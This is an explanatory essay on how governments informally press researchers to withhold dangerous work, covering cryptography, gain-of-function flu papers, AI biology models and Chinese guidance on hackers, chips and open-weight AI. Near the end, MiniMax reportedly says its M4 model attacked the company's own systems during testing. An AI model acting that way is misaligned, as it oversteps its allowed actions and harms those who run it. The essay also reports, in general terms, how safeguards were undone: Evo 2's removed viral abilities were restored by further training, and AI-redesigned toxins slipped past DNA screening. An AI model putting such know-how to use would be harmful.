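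The informal pressure in this episode came from Washington, where officials objected that a foreign government was demanding access to Americans' data. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But in October the *Financial Times* reported that the Home Office had issued a new order in September, this time limited to British users. Apple said then that it still could not offer the feature to new customers in Britain. American lobbying seems to have narrowed the order without restoring British users' encryption.

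### Why some requests worked

In the 1970s hardly anyone except governments bought encryption. Inman remembered drug dealers as the only other customers. A company in that market had to care what the NSA thought, and Xerox apparently cared enough to hold back a paper, even though only one of its divisions sold to the agency. Once banks and software companies needed encryption too, researchers could find money, jobs and readers elsewhere. The voluntary review could not survive in this larger market because it depended on a small group willing to humour one agency.

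Whether the work was still secret mattered at least as much. The NSA kept differential cryptanalysis out of print for so long because only the agency and IBM's team knew about it, and IBM agreed to say nothing. In the other cases, officials acted after the information had spread. Rosenblum could see in 1978 that the techniques in Nicolai's scrambler were already in public use, Rivest's readers already had the idea from *Scientific American*, and Xerox had given away Merkle's paper before anyone objected. A request for silence works only if everyone who holds a copy agrees to it, so one person like Gilmore can defeat it.

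Publishing a technique does not put it into products. Cryptographers had known for decades how to encrypt a backup so that only its owner could read it, but that knowledge did little for iPhone customers until Apple built the feature and turned it on. RSA kept Dual EC as its default for six years after Shumow and Ferguson described the flaw to a room of experts. Even a product with millions of customers is vulnerable to pressure if one company chooses the settings for all of them, because officials have only that company to persuade.

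## Biology since 2001: requests to journals and pauses in funding

Biologists work in a much larger field than the cryptographers who accepted voluntary review in the 1980s. Their research also raises a different fear, that a published method might help somebody start an epidemic. In February 2001 Australian scientists reported in the *Journal of Virology* that they had accidentally made mousepox, a mouse disease related to smallpox, much deadlier. They had been altering the virus to control pests by making mice infertile. The new virus killed mice that should have resisted it, including some vaccinated ones, and critics worried that somebody would try something similar with smallpox. The journal printed the paper in full. That autumn, letters containing anthrax spores killed five people in the United States, and some politicians began to ask whether journals should publish such work.

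American officials had little formal power over these papers. NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan signed in 1985, lets the government classify research but otherwise leaves fundamental science unrestricted. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation for Dual-Use and Gain-of-Function Research of Concern* describes the choice as open publication or classification, "and nothing in between". Most university biologists worked outside classified laboratories, so officials had to ask if they wanted a paragraph removed.

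### Editors take on the decision

In January 2003 a group of journal editors, scientists and officials met in Washington to discuss how to handle dangerous papers. Their *Statement on Scientific Publication and Security* (2003) left the decision to editors. If an editor concluded that publishing a paper would do more harm than good, the authors should change it or the journal should reject it. The signatories agreed that some information was too dangerous to publish but admitted that they could not define it. They also wanted papers to contain enough detail for other scientists to repeat the work, which is often the detail a terrorist would need.

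The 32 signatories included the editors of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS), an official from the White House science office and one from the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons. The statement does not mention any government request. But Hagmann reports in *Scientific publishers consider censoring "dangerous" research* that some people saw it as an attempt to pre-empt regulation. They had some reason to, since Parney Albright of the Department of Homeland Security warned scientists that same year to devise their own process before the public demanded that the government do it. This looks like anticipatory compliance, with officials present while it was being worked out.

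Editors then made little use of the power. *A New Approach* reports that when a paper contained information that might make a virus more dangerous, editors almost always published it in full. They usually asked the authors to say more about their safety precautions, and often ran an editorial explaining why the work was useful.

### Poisoned milk and the 1918 virus

Two cases in 2005 tested the arrangement. Lawrence Wein, a professor of management science at Stanford, and his student Yifan Liu had modelled an attack on the American milk supply with botulinum toxin, estimating how many people could die and which safeguards would prevent the deaths. PNAS accepted their paper. On 27 May Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the US Department of Health and Human Services, wrote to Bruce Alberts, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, which publishes PNAS, asking the academy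 not to print the paper. A department spokesman, quoted in a press report that the blog Educational Whisper (2005) reposted, called the paper "a road map" and said the department had never before asked a journal to remove an accepted paper.

The objection surprised Wein. He told CBS News that he had discussed the paper with the health department, the White House, the Department of Homeland Security and the dairy industry the previous autumn. A health department official had then asked for a copy. Wein sent one, heard nothing and assumed that nobody minded.

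The academy delayed the paper and met government officials to hear their concerns. It published on 28 June, four weeks after agreeing to wait, according to The Scientist's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper after all*. BioEd Online's *Bioterror paper gets online* reports that the text had no substantive changes. Alberts argued in an editorial that such analysis can make a country safer. Simonson criticized the decision to publish. Wein thought the journal had been right to wait and listen, but he had himself described the danger on 30 May in an opinion article in the *New York Times*, which has many more readers than PNAS.

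The other case concerned the influenza virus of 1918, which killed an estimated 50 million people. In October 2005 *Nature* and *Science* published papers that completed its genetic sequence and described experiments with a reconstructed virus. Before publication, *Science* consulted the heads of three government health bodies, who all favoured publishing. At the last minute Michael Leavitt, the health secretary, insisted on a review by the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that the government had just set up. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, maintained that under the 1985 directive he could publish regardless of the board's decision, and that he would.

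The board unanimously recommended publication, so Kennedy never had to act on what he had said. Two senior officials, Fauci and Gerberding (2005), defended the decision in *Unmasking the 1918 Influenza Virus*. They argued that the techniques were already available to anyone determined to use them and that the findings would help scientists recognise the next pandemic. Paul Keim, a microbiologist on the board, later wished it had taken more time.

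The health department tried to stop publication of a mathematical model of poisoned milk, and a few months later endorsed papers on the 1918 influenza virus, one of the deadliest in history. Officials may have judged the benefits differently. But government laboratories had done much of the 1918 research, and an agency is likely to see the value of its own work more easily than the value of an outsider's work that exposes a weakness in the country's defences.

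### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people and does not spread easily between them, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, paid two teams to investigate whether the virus could evolve to spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier led one at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo. Both teams made viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people.

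Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) quotes him as saying that someone had convinced him "to do something really, really stupid". He sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

American officials asked the NSABB to review both papers. On 12 October eight of its members received the manuscripts by courier, with instructions to destroy them afterwards. Over the next five and a half weeks the whole board joined in and members exchanged hundreds of emails, according to *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, a *Nature* article in *Scientific American*. On 21 November the board recommended that the journals print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Only approved scientists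 and health officials would receive the full version. The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist on the board, at first opposed redaction but changed his mind when he saw how easily others could repeat the work.

The board had no legal power to enforce this, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. The health department accepted the advice and passed it on to the authors and editors. The government called the recommendations "non-binding" in NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (20 December 2011) and promised to work on a secure way to share the missing details with people who needed them.

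The journals were willing to cooperate and planned to print partial versions in March. But Bruce Alberts, who had dealt with the milk paper and was now the editor of *Science*, made this conditional on a written government plan for giving the omitted material to responsible scientists, according to *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. He was also uncomfortable with the role that editors had accepted in 2003. "The supreme court of decision-making on these things should not be me," he said in February, as *US journal editor backs change to bird flu policy* (2012) reported.

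Meanwhile, in January 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in experiments that might make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. They defended the research as safe and important, but acknowledged the "intense public debate" and said they wanted time to find solutions. The pause lasted a year. It was voluntary, but the scientists had good reason to offer it because their main funder was writing new rules and the NIH had disclosed that board members were discussing a moratorium on the broad communication of such research. By pausing their experiments instead, the researchers stayed free to argue for publishing the results they already had.

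The secure sharing system was never created. Ken Berns, a geneticist on the board, said in *One Study, Two Paths* (2012) that "no agency was willing to take it on". Francis Collins, the director of the NIH, told the board that export controls and foreign freedom-of-information laws would make it impossible to set one up quickly. Selective sharing could also endanger a 2011 international agreement, reached after years of argument, to exchange flu viruses and information about them. Officials in countries such as Indonesia, where H5N1 had ruined poultry farmers, saw the plan to redact the papers as an attempt to keep the findings from them.

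In February a group of mostly academic flu researchers met at the World Health Organization in Geneva and called for full publication. The NIH then asked the board to reconsider, and the board met on 29 and 30 March to review revised manuscripts. It now had to choose between full publication and none. The members unanimously backed publishing Kawaoka's paper and voted 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

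The official explanation was that the evidence had changed. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, cited clarifications in the papers, unpublished data and security information, and said the revised texts did not appear to allow direct misuse. This explanation had some merit, because the researchers had explained that the viruses were not necessarily lethal to ferrets, which some board members had not realised. But David Relman, a microbiologist who voted against Fouchier's paper, said he had seen no new data that made the virus less worrying, and Keim said that even the members who voted for publication were uneasy. Keim and several others still thought controlled access would have been best. The papers therefore probably appeared in full at least partly because nobody could organise a partial release.

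Some people suspected pressure in favour of publication. The NIH had paid for the research, managed the board judging it and funded several of the board's members. Michael Imperiale, a virologist on the board, admitted thinking that a vote against publication might harm his own funding, but said he followed his conscience in voting for it. Anthony Fauci, who ran the NIH institute for infectious diseases, called the idea of such revenge "preposterous". Another member, Michael Osterholm, complained in a leaked letter that the March presentations had been one-sided and designed to favour publication.

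### A licence to publish

Fouchier also had to deal with his own government. According to van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, the American dispute surprised Dutch ministers, who saw an export licence as their only instrument. Many Dutch officials would have liked to block the paper outright, but no law let them. European export controls, meant to stop the spread of weapons technology, did cover applied research in biology, so the government argued that sending the manuscript to an American journal would be an export. In March 2012, CIDRAP's *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported that the trade minister, Henk Bleker, thought he could prevent publication by refusing a licence.

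The controls do not apply to fundamental research, and Fouchier said his work was fundamental. But he had also described it as a way to prevent bird flu or find vaccines, which weakened his case. At first he planned to publish without a licence. A ministry spokeswoman replied that he could face up to six years in prison and $102,000 in fines, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. He applied under protest, and CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that he had received the licence.

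The Erasmus Medical Center then went to court to challenge the licence requirement. A district court sided with the government in September 2013, which meant, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, that similar studies would need permits too. An appeal court annulled the ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because the centre already had its licence and so had no grounds for complaint, and it did not decide whether the paper had needed one.

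Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that a researcher who objected to the rule would now have to sue before applying, which could hold up a paper for years. He doubted that anybody would dare to publish first and see what happened. The threat of prison was formal law, but nobody knew whether the law applied. An unclear legal duty can work much like an informal request, because a scientist in a hurry to publish would probably apply just to be safe.

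### Conditions on grants

An agency that funds research can stop it without banning it, by withholding the money. The NSABB had received the bird flu papers only after the experiments were finished. On 29 March 2012, while the board was still meeting, the government issued a policy to catch such projects earlier. Agencies had to look for risky work in the research they funded, using a list of 15 pathogens and toxins and seven kinds of dangerous result. A year later the health department added stricter rules for H5N1. To be funded, a proposal to make the virus more transmissible had to meet seven criteria, including that such a virus could arise naturally and that no safer experiment would answer the same question. Officials above the NIH made the final decision.

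In October 2014 the White House paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous or more transmissible. A series of accidents at government laboratories prompted the pause. The laboratories had shipped live anthrax by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox and contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. None of the accidents involved a deliberately enhanced virus. The White House also encouraged scientists with existing grants or private money to pause such experiments voluntarily.

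The pause was less strict than it had looked when officials announced it. It stopped 21 projects, but the NIH later let ten of them continue, five on influenza and five on MERS, according to the *New York Times* in December 2017. Agency heads could approve work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security.

The health department ended its pause in December 2017, when it adopted a new review for experiments that might create an "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen", a germ made so much more transmissible or harmful that it could cause a pandemic. The department reviewed only four proposals in the next seven years. It approved two with changes, paid for only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. Epstein reports that this small number surprised people who had helped write the policy.

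It is also hard to reconcile with a survey of biosafety staff at American research institutions. When Gillum and colleagues asked whether their institutions did research that might generate such pathogens, 63 of 361 respondents said yes. Some of the 63 may have worked at the same place, but Epstein thinks they came from "many tens of institutions". He argues that either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the research was escaping review. Some scientists objected to the wording because they had to say what an experiment was "reasonably anticipated" to produce when its purpose was to find out. Epstein replies that a policy meant to prevent dangerous experiments has to apply before their results are known.

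A funder can also write a private rule into one grant. The NIH decided that neither the pause nor the later review applied to its grant for coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, but it required the work to stop if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. This requirement became public years later, during the political argument over whether the COVID-19 pandemic had started in that laboratory.

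In May 2024 the White House replaced the earlier policies with a single one, due to take effect a year later. It covered more experiments, including some previously exempt surveillance and vaccine research. Epstein considers it an improvement in most respects but criticises it for dropping the requirement that an enhanced virus be a credible source of a future pandemic. Without that test, researchers could justify creating a new danger by pointing to the general value of knowledge.

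On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research. The order halted federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and required agencies to stop funding such work in countries of concern, including China. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The White House science office had 120 days to write the replacement policy.

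The NIH asked its grant holders to identify affected projects themselves, which gave them a strong reason to interpret the order broadly. In July 2025 *Science* reported that the agency had told researchers to suspend dozens of studies, including work on tuberculosis, which few people had in mind during the H5N1 dispute. The White House missed its September deadline for the new policy.

All these rules depended on federal money. A company or foundation that paid for its own experiments could ignore them, and Epstein notes that only a new law, or new regulations under an existing one, could change that. The 2025 order called for a strategy for privately funded research, including proposals for legislation.

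### What binding controls cost

The pauses affected too few projects for anyone to measure their effect by counting papers. Better data exist on two American laws, passed after the attacks of 2001, that imposed security rules on laboratories holding "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that the government considers most useful as weapons. These were formal rules with criminal penalties, so the data are evidence of how controls can affect research, but not of what an informal request can do.

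Dias, Casman and colleagues (2010) counted papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, and compared them with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws don't cover. *Biosecurity laws hobble research* (Grant) gives the figures for anthrax, and *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research* (Graber) gives those for Ebola. Dividing $1 million by the number of papers gives the cost per paper.

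| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

Output per dollar hardly changed for *Klebsiella*. Researchers blamed the paperwork and the cost of guards, cameras and walls. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at a US Army laboratory, said clearance to enter the most secure area had taken about a month in 1998. New staff now waited six to nine months just to begin training at a lower level, she said. She had also spent nine months trying to get a virus sample from Germany, taken from an American soldier who had died of the infection.

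The laws did not drive scientists out of the field overall. The numbers of papers and authors both rose, although individual authors entered and left the field more quickly. Collaboration between American and foreign scientists grew in Ebola research but shrank in part of anthrax research.

The rules were probably not the only cause of the fall in output per dollar. Government spending on these pathogens rose steeply at the same time, and new laboratories take years to build and staff before they publish. The comparison with *Klebsiella* cannot separate the two causes, because research on that bacterium was not subject to the rules but also received little of the new money. The researchers' complaints make it very likely that the rules contributed, but the table cannot show how much.

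Formal controls at least leave decisions that can be counted. Between 2006 and 2013, scientists asked the government's select agent programme to review 618 experiments that might need special permission. The Federation of American Scientists' *Science Experiments Blocked Due to Safety Risks* reports that 91 did need it, and that officials approved 31 and refused 60.

### AI tools for biology

Scientists sometimes withhold dangerous details without an order or a public request. In 2013 researchers in California reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing treatments could not neutralise. They asked the journal to omit the genetic sequence, and it agreed. According to an accompanying editorial, the researchers had consulted several federal agencies, so officials knew about the plan, but the omission appears to have been the researchers' own idea. *Information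 Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that their caution may have increased the risk. Other laboratories could not easily check the claim without the sequence, and later tests showed that an existing antitoxin worked.

Developers of AI models for biology face a similar choice about training data. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA. Models of this kind learn to predict the next letter in a sequence, and the patterns they pick up help them identify which mutations matter and propose new sequences. The developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of the training data. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting how mutations would affect viruses that infect people.

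The Arc Institute presented its exclusion of some viruses from Evo 2's training data as its own precaution and did not cite any government request. EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, had removed virus and toxin data in 2024 before training the open version of its protein model ESM3. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold of 10²³ computing operations for models trained mainly on biological data, and the largest version of ESM3 used about ten times as many. Under the order, developers had to report information about powerful models but did not have to leave out any data. President Trump revoked the order a month before Evo 2 came out, and the Arc Institute still excluded the viruses, which is fairly good evidence that it was not acting on the order.

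The exclusion is also easier to reverse than the removal of a paragraph from a paper. Evo 2 is an open-weight model, so anybody can download it and continue its training. Black and colleagues did this in 2025 with sequences from 110 viruses that infect people, all already in public databases, and recovered much of the ability that the developers had tried to leave out. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can control access more tightly, as Anthropic did with the biology safeguards on its Fable 5 model.

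In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who design proteins with AI published voluntary commitments, which many others later signed. One commitment was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. A protein design is harmless until someone makes the protein, and most laboratories order the necessary DNA from a company, so screening orders can catch many kinds of misuse.

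The scientists did not say that the government had asked for this promise. But Biden's order had already announced that federally funded researchers would have to use suppliers that screened, and the White House published the details in April 2024. As in 2003, a voluntary statement came just before a rule, and scientists with federal grants were promising to do what their funders were about to require. The promise also covered privately funded signatories, to whom the grant condition did not apply. The order of May 2025 told officials to revise the screening rules within 90 days. They missed that deadline too, so the voluntary promise probably mattered more than the signatories had expected.

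In October 2025, Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several partner organisations reported in *Science* that AI tools could redesign known harmful proteins so that DNA suppliers' screening software often failed to recognise them. They tested this only on computers and did not make the proteins. They then worked with the suppliers to improve the software until it detected, on average, 97% of the designs most likely to work.

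The researchers informed the US government and the software makers before publishing, much as people who find a security flaw warn the company before describing it in public. They did not report that officials had asked them to withhold anything. The paper explained the general method and results, but the researchers divided the data and code into tiers by risk. Anyone who wants the sensitive material must apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, an independent organisation in Geneva, which checks who the applicants are and why they need it.

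This system is close to what the NSABB had wanted for the bird flu papers, but this time an organisation had agreed to run it before the paper appeared, and Microsoft helped pay for it. The task was also simpler, because only specialists in DNA screening are likely to need the Microsoft files, and the suppliers already had the improved software. In 2012, health officials in every country with infected poultry had a claim to the missing details, and some of their governments suspected that the United States would keep them to itself.

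## China since 2018: unwritten guidance to security researchers and AI developers

Chinese officials give much of their guidance in private, to companies that depend on them for permits and contracts. American officials who wanted a paper held back usually had to ask people who were free to refuse, call a newspaper or hire a lawyer. A Chinese official may telephone a company, call its managers to a meeting or send an unpublished notice. Chinese bankers, whose lending the central bank has long steered with such instructions, call them "window guidance".

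A Chinese AI company needs government approval to offer a chatbot to the public and to import American chips. Since 2026, its leading engineers have reportedly also needed permission to travel abroad. A company that refuses a request from one office may therefore have trouble with another, and it can learn little about that risk from published law. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that a key regulation on generative AI commits the state to "equal emphasis on development and security". Officials can give priority to either goal without amending the regulation.

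### The hackers who stayed at home

Security researchers look for vulnerabilities, the flaws in software that let an attacker in. A flaw unknown to the software's maker is called a zero-day, because the maker has had no days to fix it. At Pwn2Own, a yearly contest in Vancouver, researchers win money by breaking into up-to-date software, and the organisers pass the flaws to the makers to fix. Chinese teams took the top five places in 2017, according to Engadget (2018), and three of the five came from the internet company Tencent. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, noted that foreign companies from Apple to SAP had relied for years on Chinese researchers to report flaws.

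Zhou Hongyi, the head of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, objected that such discoveries "should remain in China" and called them "important strategic resources". Zhou was not a government official, but officials soon acted as he wished. Yang reports in *China discourages its hackers from foreign competitions so they don't help others* that at the end of 2017 the government told Beijing Chaitin Technology, a security company, not to enter foreign contests. A company representative confirmed this, which makes it the best-documented request in the Chinese record.

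Brian Gorenc, who ran the Pwn2Own contest, blamed the absence of Chinese hackers on "regulatory changes in some countries", as CyberScoop's *China’s government is keeping its security researchers from attending conferences* reported in March 2018. Yet the Chinese government had announced no new rule. Chinascope, summarising a Chinese-language *Financial Times* article, said that Chinese hackers, who used to attend Black Hat in Singapore in large numbers, were also absent from that month's conference.

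No Chinese team competed in Vancouver that year. The contest had only five entrants, and the organisers paid out $267,000 for 12 flaws. They admitted that the contest was smaller than some earlier ones, but the guidance was not the only reason. According to Zero Day Initiative's *Welcome to Pwn2Own 2018* (2018), some registered contestants withdrew because software makers had released patches the day before, which presumably fixed the flaws the contestants had planned to use.

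Wei Xingguo, the chief technology officer of another Chinese security company, defended the restriction in the South China Morning Post. He compared it to American limits on exporting security algorithms and said that if cybersecurity is a battlefield, "then loopholes are munitions". But the United States had published its limits on encryption, so Daniel Bernstein could read them and sue, while Chaitin had only an instruction.

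A written rule followed in September 2018, the *Notice on Regulating the Promotion of Cybersecurity Competitions*, which CSET has translated. It was narrower than the unwritten guidance. People who worked on major government or military projects needed police approval to compete abroad, and contestants had to tell the police about flaws that affected national security or stability. On a plain reading, a commercial team with no such projects could still have competed in Vancouver. Chaitin said it would focus instead on "building a more secure cyberspace in China".

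The best teams moved to the Tianfu Cup, a contest in Chengdu that started in November 2018. Hackers soon spied on Uyghurs, an ethnic minority that the Chinese state persecutes, using an iPhone attack that had won a prize at the first cup. In 2024, somebody posted files online that seemed to come from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor. In one chat, employees mentioned asking the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, for zero-days found at the cup. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher who studied the logs, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the contest was a "likely vulnerability feeder system" for the ministry. The chat suggests that i-Soon believed the ministry had the flaws, but it does not prove that the ministry handed any over.

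### The 2021 rule and Alibaba's suspension

In July 2021 the government turned its preference into law. The Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities require organisations doing business in China to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, according to Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China*. They also forbid sharing undisclosed flaws with foreigners, apart from the product's maker. Two days is rarely long enough to write and distribute a fix, so the ministry usually learns of a flaw while it can still be exploited. The regulations also cover ordinary companies, whereas the 2018 guidance had affected a few elite teams.

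Later that year an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a serious flaw in Log4j, a free component that a vast number of programs use to record events. Alibaba reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains Log4j, as security researchers normally would. In December the ministry suspended Alibaba for six months from a partnership for sharing security information, apparently because it had not told the ministry directly and promptly.

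The legal basis for the penalty is unclear. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) says the ministry may have cited a clause in Alibaba's partnership contract or the new regulations. This mattered to other companies because a contract clause would bind only the ministry's partners, while the regulations applied widely. Either way, they had seen one of the country's largest companies lose official standing after telling the people who could fix the problem, which was probably a stronger warning than the text of the rule.

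Several studies have since examined what happens to the reported flaws. USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, found that the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, exploits flaws that companies submit to the government. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) cited a Microsoft report as a sign that fears of stockpiling had "likely been realised". A later Atlantic Council report, described in The Record's *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*, concluded that information about the flaws goes to state-sponsored hackers.

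These studies are more convincing about where the reports go than about how hackers use them. When a Chinese group attacks with a zero-day, outsiders can seldom tell whether it came from a compulsory report, a contest or the group's own research. War on the Rocks' *From World Champions to State Assets* argues that China relies on a fairly small pool of elite civilian hackers to find the most valuable flaws. If so, keeping a handful of teams out of foreign contests in 2018 may have mattered more to the state than the thousands of routine reports submitted under the 2021 rule.

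American agencies also keep some flaws secret for spying. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* contrasts the Chinese rule with the US Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which officials decide whether to disclose a flaw and generally favour doing so. That process covers flaws the government already has and does not require private researchers to hand over theirs.

### Travel by AI engineers

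Officials began advising AI companies about foreign travel in much the same way. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that authorities in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang were telling executives in AI and robotics to avoid the United States and its allies unless a trip was urgent. According to RNZ (2025), executives who went had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Decoder's *China's AI experts get quiet warning to skip US travel* noted that there was no formal ban.

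The report gave two examples. The founder of an unnamed AI start-up had cancelled a trip to the United States after instructions from Beijing, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, had declined an invitation to a summit in Paris. Only the first is evidence of pressure, because Liang rarely appears in public and nobody reported that officials had told him to decline.

By May 2026 the advice had reportedly become a requirement. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that leading AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. China had long placed similar limits on nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies. Reuters' *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (2026) said it could not immediately verify the story.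 In September Bloomberg added that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives needed permission too, even for short trips. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian summary, two of Bloomberg's sources said agencies had told several specialists about this.

All these accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they fit the government's public decision in April 2026 to block the American company Meta from buying Manus, a Chinese AI start-up. Officials worried about losing both technology and staff.

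A published exit and entry regulation that took effect on 15 September 2026 lets the state stop citizens from leaving China if they break technology import or export rules in ways that endanger industrial or technological security. Someone who commits a crime abroad that endangers national security can be barred from leaving again for six months to three years after returning, according to Associated Press' *China to enforce exit bans to protect national security* (2026). The immigration authority said in the state-run Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

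As in 2018, the written rule was narrower than the reported guidance. The rule punishes people who have broken a law, while engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek reportedly need approval to travel even if they have done nothing wrong. But Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist in Singapore, said in AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that officials could define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, and that outsiders would learn the rule's real reach only from cases. An engineer deciding whether to attend a conference faces the same uncertainty.

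### Nvidia's chips and Huawei's

Advice about chips was far more demanding for AI companies, because the American company Nvidia made the processors they most wanted. In the summer of 2025, after the US government had allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, Chinese officials sent notices to Chinese companies discouraging its use. The guidance was strongest for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). In some letters, officials asked companies why they bought the H20 when Chinese chips were available, whether they needed it and whether they had found security problems in it, Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported.

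A question like that applies pressure without forbidding anything, because a manager would have to sign the answer. Sources in a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *China Cautions Tech Firms Over Nvidia H20 AI Chip Purchases*, said that officials had not told the companies to stop buying. Reuters and Bloomberg both relied on anonymous sources, but they described the same campaign independently, and Nvidia responded publicly that the H20 was "not a military product". A less reliable website, citing unnamed people, reported that the internet regulator went further in September 2025 and ordered ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to stop buying and testing two Nvidia models.

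Beijing used its control of imports to restrict the H200, a much more powerful chip. The United States began considering export licences for it in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, but China withheld import approval for most of the chips. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Two people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) said that about 600,000 chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November. Several large internet companies had received around 10,000 each.

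Nvidia confirmed the interruption on 17 November, when Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said it had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping them. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that she gave no reason, so the link to Beijing's policy still depends on anonymous sources. The stockpile suggests that persuasion was no longer enough, since Chinese companies had wanted chips that their government would not let in.

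Following official advice about chips had already delayed one of DeepSeek's models. After the company released R1 in January 2025, officials encouraged it to train its next model on Ascend processors from the Chinese company Huawei, according to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together for weeks, so unstable hardware can ruin a run. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* says that DeepSeek could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site. The company then went back to Nvidia chips for training.

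OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's next AI model delayed by attempt to use Chinese chips* summarizes the same newspaper article, so it adds no new evidence. If the account is right, officials influenced DeepSeek's decision to try Chinese chips and delayed its model as a result, but they could not change which chips worked.

### Open weights

DeepSeek and other Chinese developers have released many open-weight models. Webster argued in August 2026 that because Beijing could stop these releases "through legal or other means", it evidently did not regard the models released so far as an unacceptable risk. Open models win Chinese companies users and attention abroad, and let companies that are short of chips leave running the models to others. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for more openness but also for better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster concluded that the government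 had not yet decided how to balance the two.

Developers became more cautious before any public decision. On 3 December DeepSeek published a 12-page risk policy under which it separately approves offering a model online and releasing its weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains that the company will compare each new model with the strongest one that anybody can already download and with leading closed models. The comparison makes sense as a safety measure because withholding a model does little good if an equally capable one is freely available.

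MiniMax, another Chinese developer, restricted some abilities in the public version of its M4 model and offered them only to selected research institutions in China. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax said M4 had broken modern encryption schemes, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and attacked the company's own systems during testing. Webster had thought such hacking ability could eventually turn Beijing against open releases.

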